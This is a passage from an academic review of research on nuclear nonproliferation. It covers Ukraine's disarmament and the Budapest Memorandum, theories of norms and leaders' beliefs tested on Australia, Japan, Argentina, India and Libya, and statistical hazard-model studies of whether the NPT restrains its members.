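Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, made the opposite argument while the outcome was still open. He thought Russia and Ukraine were likely to become rivals because they shared a long, unprotected border. In his view, Ukraine could not hold off a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces, no other state would give it a meaningful guarantee, and a large Ukrainian army would make war more likely than a nuclear arsenal would. According to the abstract, the United States should accept that Ukraine, "come what may, will keep its nuclear weapons". The Rada voted to join the NPT less than a year and a half later.

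Mearsheimer was right that no guarantee would come and right to worry about Russia, but his theory wrongly predicted that Ukraine would keep its weapons. The government gave them up even though threats seemed to be growing in 1992 and 1993 and public support for keeping the weapons was rising. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the norms model.

Ukraine's lack of control over the weapons makes its disarmament weaker evidence for norms. It did not have a working deterrent to renounce, so its decision was closer to restraint than to South Africa's reversal. To get one, it would have had to take over the launch system and build a warhead industry while Russia watched, with no ally to deter an attack in the meantime. Debs and Monteiro's theory, which stresses the danger a weak state faces before its bomb is ready, would predict restraint here. Volodymyr Horbulin, who advised Kuchma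 on national security, later said that the main obstacle was a lack of time and money.

Some Ukrainians also had a security reason for disarming. Vasylenko feared that shared nuclear forces would keep the country tied to Moscow. The same issue came up in July 1993, when General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of the Rada, proposed keeping the SS-24s as a deterrent. Sagan cites Tolubko as an example of domestic pressure to keep the arsenal, but the memorandum Budjeryn found shows that he wanted to operate it jointly with Russia to deter the United States. The foreign ministry replied that Moscow would agree only if the two countries formed a close political and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid.

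Some of Budjeryn's documents also support Sagan. In February 1993 the foreign ministry advised against keeping the weapons, warning that the world would see Ukraine as a rule-breaker and that other countries close to having a bomb might follow its example. That summer it also warned of isolation and sanctions. These were internal papers, so the ministry had less reason to write for effect. But it is unclear from them whether the ministry believed in the treaty's rule or only feared the consequences of breaking it, because the rule helped determine whom other governments would punish.

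The NPT had a clearer effect on what the United States demanded. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, at first welcomed the spread of Soviet weapons beyond Russia because it would break up the old Soviet arsenal and help the new states stay independent. But the State Department feared that new nuclear states would damage the NPT just before a 1995 conference to decide how long the treaty would last, and its view prevailed. If American policy had rested only on the military threat to the United States, Ukraine might have found more sympathy for keeping some weapons, at least for a while.

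Ukraine used the same succession argument to claim both the conventional weapons and the nuclear warheads on its territory. Nobody seriously disputed that it had inherited the tanks and aircraft, but its claim to the warheads conflicted with the NPT. Budjeryn thinks that without the treaty, American and Russian pressure might have backfired, and disarmament would have taken longer and required more effort. This claim is more modest than saying the norm decided the matter, and it fits the evidence better. Ukraine was poor, isolated and dependent on the powers that wanted it to disarm. The NPT helped to unite those powers and left Ukraine without a respectable way to keep even part of the arsenal.

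### Assurances and guarantees

A security guarantee obliges the state that gives it to come to another's defence. A security assurance is a promise about the giver's own conduct, such as respecting a border, and it may also commit the giver to consult or to raise a violation at the UN. Ukraine asked for guarantees. The Ukrainian and Russian versions of the Budapest Memorandum use that word, but the English version uses "assurances".

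In the memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. As they had with other non-nuclear members of the NPT, they also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, with certain exceptions, and to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if another state attacked or threatened Ukraine with them. The only new provision was that the signatories would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

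Experts have disagreed about the Budapest Memorandum's legal force. *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (Högklint, 2025) describes it as a non-binding statement of intent, and Budjeryn also said in April 2022 that it was not legally binding. The Forum for Ukrainian Studies titled a later interview with her *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding*. The answer affects whether Russia broke this particular agreement as a matter of law, but even a fully binding memorandum would have obliged the United States and Britain only to keep their own promises, not to fight Russia if it broke its promises.

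Ukraine's leaders understood how little protection the pledges offered. After signing them, Kuchma said that if Russia went into Crimea the next day, "no one will even raise an eyebrow". Budjeryn notes that the pledges were essentially those the United States had offered in 1992, so two years of bargaining had improved the financial terms and the document's status much more than the protection.

### Whether disarming was a mistake

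Russian troops without insignia began seizing Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine requested consultations under the memorandum, and the American and British foreign ministers met its representative in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. Russia argued that it had signed the memorandum with a different government. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2022), Budjeryn replied that states make agreements with countries, whoever governs them.

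The same month, Marginal Revolution's *John Mearsheimer on Ukraine and nuclear weapons, in 1993* (2014) called Mearsheimer's 1993 article prescient. Russia's full invasion in 2022 brought it many more readers. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) argued that states should learn from Ukraine's fate to rely on power rather than treaties. Högklint blames the other signatories for pressing Ukraine to disarm but giving it only a soft promise in return. He concludes that nuclear weapons have proved the only sure way for a state to protect itself.

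In her interview with Arms Control Today, Budjeryn said that disarming had been the right decision. She thinks the popular story, in which Ukraine gave away the world's third-largest arsenal for nothing, leaves out how much work Ukraine would have needed to do before it could use the weapons. It also leaves out the fuel, aid and normal relations with the West that Ukraine received. *Inheriting the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of her book, describes a similar conclusion there. It says Ukraine could have put together a nuclear force, but its leaders judged this unwise. The country "needed to join the international community more than it could afford to defy it".

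This reply is strong for the early 1990s. If Ukraine had tried to seize control of the arsenal, Russia might have attacked, and the West might have cut off the aid on which Ukraine depended. The reply is less conclusive about the longer term. If Ukraine had survived those years and built its own nuclear force, Russia might have been more cautious in 2014 and 2022. Nobody can know whether Ukraine would have survived that long, or whether Russia and a nuclear Ukraine would have avoided a war. Mearsheimer accepted, in a passage quoted by Duck of Minerva, that nuclear proliferation "does not axiomatically promote peace".

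Ukraine's negotiators wanted a treaty, or at least an agreed penalty for breaking the promises in the 1994 memorandum. Budjeryn says it is hard to know whether they could have obtained either, since Ukraine had little leverage over two nuclear powers that were working together. She puts more blame on what Western governments did later. They rarely presented their support for Ukraine after 2014 as a way of honouring the memorandum, and the United States stayed out of the main talks on ending the war in the east. Western governments could have given more support then even though Ukraine had given up its nuclear weapons, and without the memorandum having been worded differently.

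## 2000–2011: how norms and leaders' beliefs might restrain states

As Ukraine's case showed, it can be hard to tell whether a government believes in the rule against nuclear weapons or only fears the penalties for breaking it. Sagan's norms model did not explain in much detail how a belief held by many states changes the policy of one. After 2000, several political scientists tried to explain this, some by studying social pressure on governments and others by studying the beliefs of individual leaders.

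### Three ways to follow a norm

In *Taking Stock of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2008), the political scientist Maria Rost Rublee uses social psychology to distinguish three reasons a state might follow a norm. In persuasion, the government's preferences change and it no longer wants a bomb. In social conformity, it still wants one but gives it up to gain approval or avoid disapproval. In identification, it follows the actions of another state that matters to it, out of desire or habit.

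The kinds of restraint Rublee defines look the same from outside, because in each case the state signs the NPT and builds no nuclear weapons. But her definitions imply that each would leave different evidence inside the government and lead to different behaviour when conditions change.

| Route | What to look for in private records | What happens if the social rewards disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Officials reject the bomb even when they think they could get away with building one | Restraint continues |
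| Social conformity | Officials still see uses for a bomb but worry about isolation and lost standing | Restraint weakens |
| Identification | Officials ask what the admired state does or wants, and do little analysis of their own | Policy follows the admired state |

In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee applied this scheme to Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. She warned that states that have held back may reconsider without the social pressures that encourage restraint. By her definitions, this danger is greater for governments that merely conform than for those that have changed their minds.

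### Fear and pride

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans doubted that the treaty or its norm had held back many states that wanted a bomb. He pointed out that many countries had been able to build one but had not done so before the treaty became a real factor in the mid-1970s. India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, were democracies with normal foreign relations. The treaty's own supporters kept warning that it might collapse, so it could hardly have reassured nervous governments. Inspectors visited only the plants that states had declared, and Iraq hid much of its programme from them. Governments that held back only because they trusted their neighbours to do the same had good reason to cheat, but very few governments cheated.

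Hymans concluded that most leaders had never much wanted the bomb, and that the puzzle was why a few did. Because nobody can calculate how enemies and allies will respond to a new arsenal, or whether it will cause an accident, he expects leaders to rely on their idea of the nation. Two parts of that idea matter. An "oppositional" leader sees the nation and its main rival as us against them, while a "sportsmanlike" one may compete hard but sees both as members of some larger community. A "nationalist" leader believes the nation is naturally the rival's equal or superior, while a "subaltern" one believes it will never be the rival's equal.

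The book's second chapter, *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, derives a set of predictions from these types:

| Type of leader | Emotion | Seeks a bomb | Wants an independent nuclear industry | Resists the NPT | Seeks an ally's nuclear guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely | Likely | Perhaps |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
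| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably not |

Fear makes a leader see the threat as greater, think about it less subtly and want to act soon. It also makes the leader want relief from the fear itself, which a powerful weapon may bring even if it doesn't reduce the danger. Pride makes the leader overestimate what the country can do alone and underestimate the risk of mistakes. Hymans expects a leader with both to decide quickly and without much study, provided that the country has some nuclear experience and tense dealings with the rival, and that the leader has reasonable control of the government.

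To identify such leaders without looking at their nuclear decisions, Hymans counted the ways leaders described the outside world in major speeches and turned the counts into two scores, one for opposition and one for nationalism. In a later essay, he admits his original rules were so elaborate that others could interpret the results in several ways. He replaced those rules with simpler ones and found mostly minor differences.

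### Gorton's bid for an Australian bomb

Australia's prime ministers from Robert Menzies to William McMahon (1949–1972) all feared Asian communism, but only John Gorton tried to get a bomb. Hymans's *Isotopes and Identity* (2000) traces their nuclear decisions through Australian archives.

Menzies let Britain test nuclear weapons in Australia from 1952 and asked for nothing in return, not even the data needed to judge whether the tests were safe. In June 1961 the chiefs of staff reported that China might explode a device by the end of the year. A week later the cabinet agreed to ask Britain to recognise an obligation to provide Australia with a nuclear capability "if ever necessary". By 1963 Australian officials thought a Chinese bomb was less imminent, and they signed the partial test ban without asking for that promise. This sequence is close to what the security model predicts. But Menzies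 wanted a firmer guarantee rather than a national weapon, and even China's first test in 1964 did not lead to an Australian programme.

Gorton, who became prime minister in January 1968, had called for an Australian nuclear defence as early as 1957. In March 1968 his principal secretary and Philip Baxter, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in the Defence Committee that Australia could build a credible deterrent. James Plimsoll, the top official at External Affairs, disagreed and wanted Australia to sign the NPT. Other officials estimated that a programme able to make plutonium for 30 bombs a year would cost 144 million Australian dollars and take at most seven to ten years.

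In October 1969 Gorton announced a 500-megawatt power reactor at Jervis Bay, south of Sydney. Baxter wanted a Canadian design that ran on natural uranium and was the most useful for making plutonium. He could not openly give plutonium as his reason, and his own scientists preferred a British reactor. Meanwhile Gorton told the British high commissioner that it would be stupid to sign the NPT with no intention of ratifying it, but in February 1970 he agreed to do just that. He lost office in March 1971, McMahon shelved the reactor, and Gough Whitlam's Labor government ratified the treaty in January 1973. Gorton admitted in 1999 that he was interested in the reactor partly because it could have been used to make a bomb later.

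Who was in office seems to have mattered a great deal to Australia's nuclear policy. Realists can point out that Australia had more reason to want a bomb after Britain announced its military withdrawal from Southeast Asia, in the month Gorton took office, and President Nixon told Asian allies the next year to do more for themselves. But Plimsoll drew the opposite conclusion from the British withdrawal, and McMahon faced the same withdrawals when he shelved the reactor. The domestic politics model explains Australia's policy no better, since Baxter's commission was itself divided and one of its senior members wrote a scathing memo against the Canadian reactor.

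Australia is poor evidence for Hymans's theory, because he changed the theory to fit it. In *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2021), Hymans recalls that he had expected fear of an enemy to be enough to make leaders want the bomb. The Australian records contradicted this, so he added pride to the theory and found that it now set Gorton apart from the other Australian leaders. His scores of leaders' speeches also placed McMahon close to Gorton, although McMahon tried to stop him. In *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans replies that the scores are only one indicator and that a fuller reading of McMahon gives a different result. That may be right, but the scores are much less useful if an analyst can overrule them after learning what the leader did.

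### Argentina and India as better tests

Hymans had already revised the theory when he arrived in Argentina, where he expected to confirm that the military government of 1976–1983 had wanted a bomb. A senior nuclear official he visited at home showed him a box of secret papers, including minutes of high-level meetings, budget plans and blueprints. Hymans concluded from them that Argentina had never pursued nuclear weapons.

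This result favours Hymans's theory over simpler ones. Argentina built its own enrichment plant and rejected the NPT, which many foreign observers took as signs of a weapons programme. His theory predicts the same behaviour from proud leaders who do not see their rival as a mortal enemy. However, the official who chose to keep and share those papers had worked in the programme and had an interest in its reputation. Hymans says that later research by an Argentine historian, Diego Hurtado, supports his conclusion.

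The theory's main Indian example is Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose Hindu nationalist party came to power in March 1998. A Smith College commentary describes him as an oppositional nationalist and reports that he told his men "there was no need for much thought". India tested its weapons within two months. The theory predicts such haste, but Vajpayee could move so fast only because earlier governments had prepared the weapons. If India was already a nuclear state in 1988, as Jo and Gartzke judge, then the decision that needs explaining was made by leaders from a different political tradition. Hymans dates the decision to 1998 but concedes that the date is debatable.

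His four countries, the fourth being France, do show how poorly the older explanations account for why only two of them built a bomb. By his estimates, all four could have built one by 1961, faced a stronger power and had a well-placed nuclear bureaucracy.

### Prudence towards neighbours

T. V. Paul explained much of the same restraint without relying on norms or emotions. In his "prudential realism", states prepare mainly for what is likely, whereas many realists assume that they prepare for the worst. A state in a calm region that built a bomb could easily end up less safe, because it would alarm its neighbours, who might arm in reply, and would strain relations with its allies.

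In *Power versus Prudence* (2000), Paul expects states other than the great powers to forgo the bomb in regions of low or moderate conflict. States in long rivalries in dangerous regions are more likely to seek it. The choice also depends on how closely a state's security is tied to that of its allies and adversaries. Paul compared pairs of similar states, including Germany and Japan, Canada and Australia, Sweden and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil. Tage Erlander's private view that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable illustrates Paul's reasoning.

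Hymans objects that this moderate realism is unstable. If today's friend may become an enemy, and a nuclear war would end long before a state could build its first weapon, a careful government should build one now. Paul avoids this conclusion only by assuming that governments discount remote dangers. Most governments seem to do so, but relying on this assumption moves his theory some way towards explaining policy by what leaders believe.

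Paul's categories are also hard to apply to some of his own cases. West Germany did not build nuclear weapons, even though it lay on the most heavily armed border in Europe. Australia was far from any likely front, yet Gorton, its prime minister, wanted the option of building them. The model describes the arguments of cautious officials better than it predicts which states will acquire nuclear weapons.

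### Japan's decisions, 1964–1976

Japan is a good test of these theories because it had the industry to build a bomb when its neighbour China acquired one. China exploded its first device in October 1964, and Satō Eisaku became Japan's prime minister the next month. In December he told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if others had them, but that the Japanese public was not ready for this. In January 1965 President Johnson assured him in Washington that the United States would defend Japan.

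Johnson, in *Japan Closes the Nuclear Umbrella*, identifies a legal framework that already made it harder for Japan to acquire nuclear weapons, made up of Article 9 of the constitution, the Atomic Energy Basic Law and the international nonproliferation regime. Article 9 renounces war, but Japanese governments had argued since the 1950s that it did not forbid purely defensive nuclear weapons. The Basic Law of 1955 limits nuclear energy to peaceful uses, but parliament could have amended it.

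In December 1967 Satō announced what became the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let anyone bring them into the country. He was negotiating the return of Okinawa, where the United States kept nuclear weapons, and the opposition wanted to know whether the weapons would stay. Early in 1968 he presented the principles as part of a wider policy that included relying on the American nuclear deterrent. Parliament endorsed the principles in a resolution in November 1971.

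Meanwhile a small group of academics was studying the question in secret for the cabinet's research office. In reports from 1968 and 1970 they found that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, but that a credible force would cost far more. Japan's crowded cities would leave it very vulnerable to nuclear attack. A Japanese bomb would also alarm China, the Soviet Union and the United States, and divide the country at home. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun disclosed the study in 1994.

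Other officials wanted to keep the option open. A 1969 foreign ministry planning paper recommended that Japan have no nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Around 1970 the Defence Agency under Nakasone Yasuhiro estimated that Japan could build a bomb in five years for 200 billion yen but had nowhere to test it.

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Some conservatives did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons permanently, and the government insisted on inspections no stricter than those in Western Europe. In August 1975 President Ford publicly reaffirmed the American commitment to defend Japan against nuclear as well as conventional attack, which made ratification easier to justify.

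The secret study supports Paul's theory best. It raised concerns about how neighbours and allies would react, and concluded that a bomb would make Japan less safe. Japan could count on American protection, though, so the study does not show what it would have recommended without that protection.

Rublee puts more weight on beliefs. According to *Social psychology can be used to understand nuclear restraint* (2008), a press summary of her paper, she finds that Japan identified somewhat with the United States, but she considers persuasion the most compelling reason for its restraint, because the Japanese had changed their idea of what makes a state successful. She also argues that signing the NPT largely closed the nuclear option because people want to be consistent.

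Her argument is strongest for the Japanese public. Because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, opposition to the bomb was already stronger in Japan than anywhere else. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and by the following year more than 30 million people had signed petitions against such weapons. The public held these convictions well before the NPT, so the treaty cannot have produced them.

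Satō was not persuaded. According to American records, he told the American ambassador in January 1969 that the non-nuclear policy was nonsense. That November he agreed with Nixon that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency, which contradicted the third principle. He kept the agreement secret because he knew how voters would react. So a largely persuaded public restrained a prime minister who was conforming to its wishes. Rublee's categories describe both the public and Satō, but only if researchers apply them to groups inside the state, and then her explanation overlaps with the domestic politics model.

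Identification is harder to support. If Japan had copied the United States, it would have built nuclear weapons. Instead it followed American wishes, which a country that depends on an ally's protection has reason to do whether or not it admires the ally.

Hymans's scheme is difficult to test on Japan because it was not among the four countries he studied. Satō feared China and sought an American guarantee, as the scheme predicts for a fearful leader who doubts his country's strength. Yet he governed a booming economy and spoke of a Japanese bomb as natural to want. Without scoring his speeches, an analyst could too easily choose the leader type that fits the outcome.

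### Libya gives up its programme

Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, sought nuclear weapons for decades even though Libya had ratified the NPT in 1975. From the late 1990s he bought centrifuges, parts and a bomb design from the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked on his country's bomb.

By then Libya was already under heavy sanctions for other offences. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992 over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. It suspended them in 1999, when Libya handed over two suspects, and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay compensation. Separate American sanctions, which kept American companies out of Libya's oil industry, remained.

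Libya began offering to disarm before the Iraq war. Martin Indyk, an American official who took part in secret talks in 1999, later wrote that the Libyans had offered at the time to give up their unconventional weapons, but that Washington wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first. In March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence with a new offer. In October the Western powers had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. American and British experts soon visited Libyan sites. On 19 December, six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

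A wish to end the sanctions fits the whole sequence better than the Iraq war, which officials in the Bush administration credited, or the seizure of the cargo. The war probably made Gaddafi more eager to finish the talks, but it cannot explain the offer of 1999. The seizure made further denial pointless, but the talks were already about six months old. Gaddafi also had little to lose, because Libya had bought many centrifuge parts but lacked essential ones, had enriched no uranium for a bomb, and seems to have had nobody able to use the bomb design.

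Social conformity comes closest of Rublee's three routes to explaining why Gaddafi ended Libya's nuclear programme. Nothing suggests that he had come to think the bomb illegitimate, and he clearly wanted other governments to accept him. But acceptance also meant oil investment and safety from attack, so it is impossible to say how much he valued the approval itself. Hymans's theory can explain why a proud and suspicious ruler began the programme. It is less helpful in explaining why he ended it, because Hymans expects leaders to become more committed to a nuclear decision after making it, though he allows that they can reverse it.

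The United States flew out the first equipment in January 2004, lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he sent his army against them. In March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO led an air campaign, and rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October. North Korea's foreign ministry had said in March that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenceless.

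It is uncertain whether a nuclear weapon would have saved Gaddafi. The uprising began inside Libya, and in 2003 his programme was still years from producing a weapon. But NATO would probably have hesitated to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. Western governments had offered Gaddafi normal relations in 2003 and had not promised to keep him in power, but other rulers were unlikely to care about the difference. His overthrow did most damage to restraint that depends on rewards, because it showed that the states offering acceptance could withdraw it.

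### Interests, power and broken rules

Norms and interests usually favor the same choice, so all of these theories are hard to prove. Japan's public was horrified by nuclear weapons, but the country also had an American security guarantee. Libya wanted to repair its reputation, but it also wanted to escape sanctions. A supporter of norms can answer, much as Sagan argued about Ukraine, that the norm helped create some of these interests. Satō's secrecy about his agreement on Okinawa is also useful evidence, because the agreement strengthened Japan's protection and he would have had little reason to hide it if nobody had cared about the norm.

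Another objection is that powerful states made the rule and enforce it when it suits them. Akiyama, in *America's Nuclear Nonproliferation Order and Japan-US Relations* (2017), describes the nonproliferation order as built on American initiative. Tannenwald's *The Great Unraveling* (2018) outlines the realist view that norms reflect the distribution of power and change with it. Enforcement has been uneven. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with states that refuse full inspections, while Iran and North Korea faced sanctions.

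This account explains which states get punished better than it explains why so few break the rule. As Hymans observed, enforcement was weak for decades, yet most states capable of building nuclear weapons did not cheat. Powerful states did much to establish the rule, but they do not fully control how others use it. Weaker states, for instance, use the treaty's review conferences to criticize the nuclear powers for failing to disarm.

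Tannenwald writes that a norm can survive some violations, although growing non-compliance weakens it over time. In *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm* (2026), Hultman and Norris review research on why some norms last. One finding is that norms decay when states challenge them and nobody punishes the violation. Another is that a norm withstands challenges better when it is written into law, is supported by institutions and belongs to a larger group of related norms.

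North Korea's case fits the first finding fairly well. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within days, and neither South Korea nor Japan built a bomb in response. But both had American protection, so their restraint may be weak evidence of the norm's effect. Syria's use of chemical weapons raises a similar question about the norm against those weapons, which Richard Price examines in *The Prague Agenda* (2018), a collection edited by Smetana and Tallis. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, Syria denied responsibility but, under threat of American air strikes, joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, though its forces later used them again.

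Open withdrawal may be a greater danger than secret violation. Hultman and Norris point out that in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Lithuania also left the one banning cluster munitions. All cited the threat to their security. Both bans were written into law and closely tied to the wider rules protecting civilians, but that did not stop these states from leaving once the danger seemed close. All five stayed in the NPT, perhaps because they regard nuclear weapons as different from mines, but their NATO membership and the much greater difficulty of making a nuclear bomb could also explain it.

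## 2002–2022: counting the cases and testing the explanations statistically

Historians have mostly studied states that built a bomb or came close. Such cases cannot show whether threatened states pursue nuclear weapons more often than safe ones, because they leave out the threatened states that never tried. From the early 2000s, political scientists tested this by comparing nearly every country, year by year. They needed a list of the states that had tried to get the bomb, and they have never fully agreed on one.

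### Whose programmes count

In 2002 Levite argued that scholars had paid too little attention to states that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. He found a surprisingly large number of documented reversals and warned that gaps and biases in the evidence might have skewed earlier theories. He gave the United States most of the credit for the small number of nuclear states, because it had created a political climate that encouraged others to hold back.

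Levite's list is much longer than some later ones. Jo and Gartzke count 21 states with weapons programmes up to 2002 and, according to their notes, Levite adds 13 more. Eight of the 13 tried and gave up (Austria, Canada, Egypt, Indonesia, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland), three had weapons and gave them up (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine), and two were still trying (Algeria and Libya). Jo and Gartzke also list Romania among Levite's additions, although they date a Romanian programme to 1981–1989.

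Bleek wanted to settle such disagreements, so he documented each date, gave plausible alternatives and noted where other scholars differed. Even his own total is uncertain, because two summaries of his 2017 paper, published in the same month, give different numbers of weapons programmes, 17 and 16.

The lists differ mainly because they use different categories. Bleek's 31 explorers include governments that only considered a programme. *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (Müller and Schmidt, 2010) covers states that gave up "nuclear weapon activities", which is also a looser category than a programme. The choice of category changes the apparent success rate. Ten states got the bomb, which is about a third of Bleek's 31 explorers but well over half of his 17 states with programmes. The number of states that have given up finished weapons is either one or four, depending on whether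 the Soviet warheads in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine count as theirs.

Dates cause as much trouble as definitions. These five codings by Jo and Gartzke all affect how well the NPT seems to work:

| State | Programme dates in Jo and Gartzke | Reason to doubt them | In the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1971–1975 | Project 890 continued until December 1976 | From April 1975 |
| Taiwan | 1967–1976 | Secret research continued until 1988 | From 1970 |
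| Libya | None | Gaddafi bought centrifuges and a bomb design | From 1975 |
| Argentina | 1976–1990 | Hymans concluded that it never sought a weapon | From 1995 |
| Iran | 1974–1978, then from 1984 | The activity of 1974 could have been civilian | From 1970 |

Correcting the dates for South Korea, Taiwan and Libya would add years in which treaty members were working on a bomb. If Hymans is right about Argentina, a long programme outside the treaty would be removed from the data. All four changes would make the treaty look weaker, while dropping Iran's first programme would make it look stronger. Jo and Gartzke also record no Australian programme because, they say, Australia only took part in a British project in the 1950s, but that does not account for John Gorton's attempt to get a suitable reactor in 1969.

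### How a hazard model works

The data for these studies have one row for each country in each year, so Belgium in 1961 and Belgium in 1962 are separate rows. Each row records whether the country started a programme that year, along with conditions that might have influenced it, such as its rivals, income and alliances. A country stays in the comparison until it starts a programme or the data end, and each year without a start lowers the estimated risk.

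The hazard is the chance that a country without a nuclear weapons programme starts one in a given year. Jo and Gartzke's notes list 24 starts, counting two each for India, Yugoslavia and Iran. Their capability data cover 192 countries and 8,278 country-years. A programme was already running in roughly 600 of those country-years, so the average hazard was about 0.3 percent a year.

A hazard model estimates how much each condition raises or lowers this risk. The usual form is

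h = h₀ × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀ is the hazard when every condition is zero, each x is a condition and each b measures its effect. Suppose x₁ is 1 for states with a great-power ally and 0 for the rest. Then exp(b₁) is the hazard ratio for having such an ally. A ratio of 0.5 means an ally halves the yearly risk, and 2 means an ally doubles it. The model applies the same ratio to Norway as to Iraq unless the researcher allows the effect to differ between states.

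### Threats, capacity and trade

Singh and Way used hazard models to study how states move through the stages of exploring, pursuing and acquiring a bomb. They also used multinomial logit, which estimates the chance that a country is at each stage in a given year. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power guarantee and low integration in the world economy.

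The results on threats and guarantees match the security model's predictions. The result on economic integration fits Solingen's theory that coalitions that favour open markets avoid nuclear programmes. But nuclear programmes could also reduce economic integration, at least in their later stages, because other governments restrict trade with states they suspect of building a bomb. South Africa, for example, was under a UN arms embargo and had lost its American reactor fuel before it finished its first weapon.

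Jo and Gartzke treated starting a programme and possessing weapons as separate steps. To measure what a state could build, they gave it one point for each of seven resources: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, electronics and explosives specialists, nitric acid production, and electricity production. They inferred the skills from what a country produced, so any country that made crude steel or aluminium counted as having metallurgists. The index leaves out enrichment and reprocessing plants, the hardest part of a programme to build, so it measures general industrial capacity more than closeness to a bomb.

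*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) found that security threats and technical capability made a weapons programme more likely. Threats, economic capacity and domestic politics helped explain which states ended up with weapons. Members of the NPT were less likely to start a programme, but the treaty had not reduced proliferation across the international system. Both findings about the treaty can be true if many of its members would have forgone weapons without it.

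### Whether the NPT restrains its members

Statistical studies disagree about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared 13 of them. Six had found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes states that joined because they did not want a bomb from states that wanted one but joined under pressure and then found a programme too difficult or risky. Some states may also have joined under one government and regretted it under the next. All of these states look the same in the data, and all have reason to claim they never wanted a bomb.

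A made-up example shows how misleading it can be to compare treaty members with non-members. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have little interest in the bomb and a 0.1 percent chance of starting a programme each year. The other 20 are interested and have a 5 percent chance. All 80 uninterested states join the treaty, along with four of the interested ones, and joining changes nobody's behaviour. The average annual risk is then 0.33 percent for members and 5 percent for non-members, a fifteenfold difference even though the treaty has had no effect.

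Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to remove this bias by matching. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to ratify. In the matched sample, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. They concluded that the treaty had significantly restrained its members.

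The gap is large, but 6.65 percent cannot be an ordinary state's annual chance of starting a programme. At that rate, 50 states outside the treaty would start more than three programmes a year, whereas Jo and Gartzke count only seven such starts from 1970 to 2002. The figure probably includes years when a programme was already under way. If so, the ratio between the two figures, about 0.17, equals the ratio between the risks of starting a programme only if programmes last about as long inside the treaty as outside it.

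On that assumption, 0.17 can serve as a hazard ratio, and a yearly risk can be converted into a 20-year risk. A state with a yearly risk of 0.3 percent has a 99.7 percent chance of not starting a programme in a given year. Its chance of not starting one in 20 years is 0.997 to the 20th power, or 94.2 percent, so the risk that it starts one is 5.8 percent. Membership cuts the yearly risk to 0.051 percent and the 20-year risk to about 1 percent.

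| Type of state | Yearly risk outside the NPT | Over 20 years | Yearly risk inside | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3% | 5.8% | 0.051% | 1.0% |
| Highly threatened | 5% | 64% | 0.85% | 16% |

The same ratio therefore matters far more for a few highly threatened states than for most of the treaty's members. Over 20 years, membership would prevent about five programmes among 100 average states, and about the same number among just ten highly threatened ones. An estimate that is right on average but wrong for these ten would be a poor measure of what the treaty achieves.

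CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's result the most credible statistical answer so far, and notes that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse it. However, a government's private wish for a bomb could be that large an influence. Governments hide that wish, and matching can balance only what researchers can observe. Sweden, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, for example, had given up their weapons options before they joined the treaty, so matching could wrongly attribute their restraint to it.

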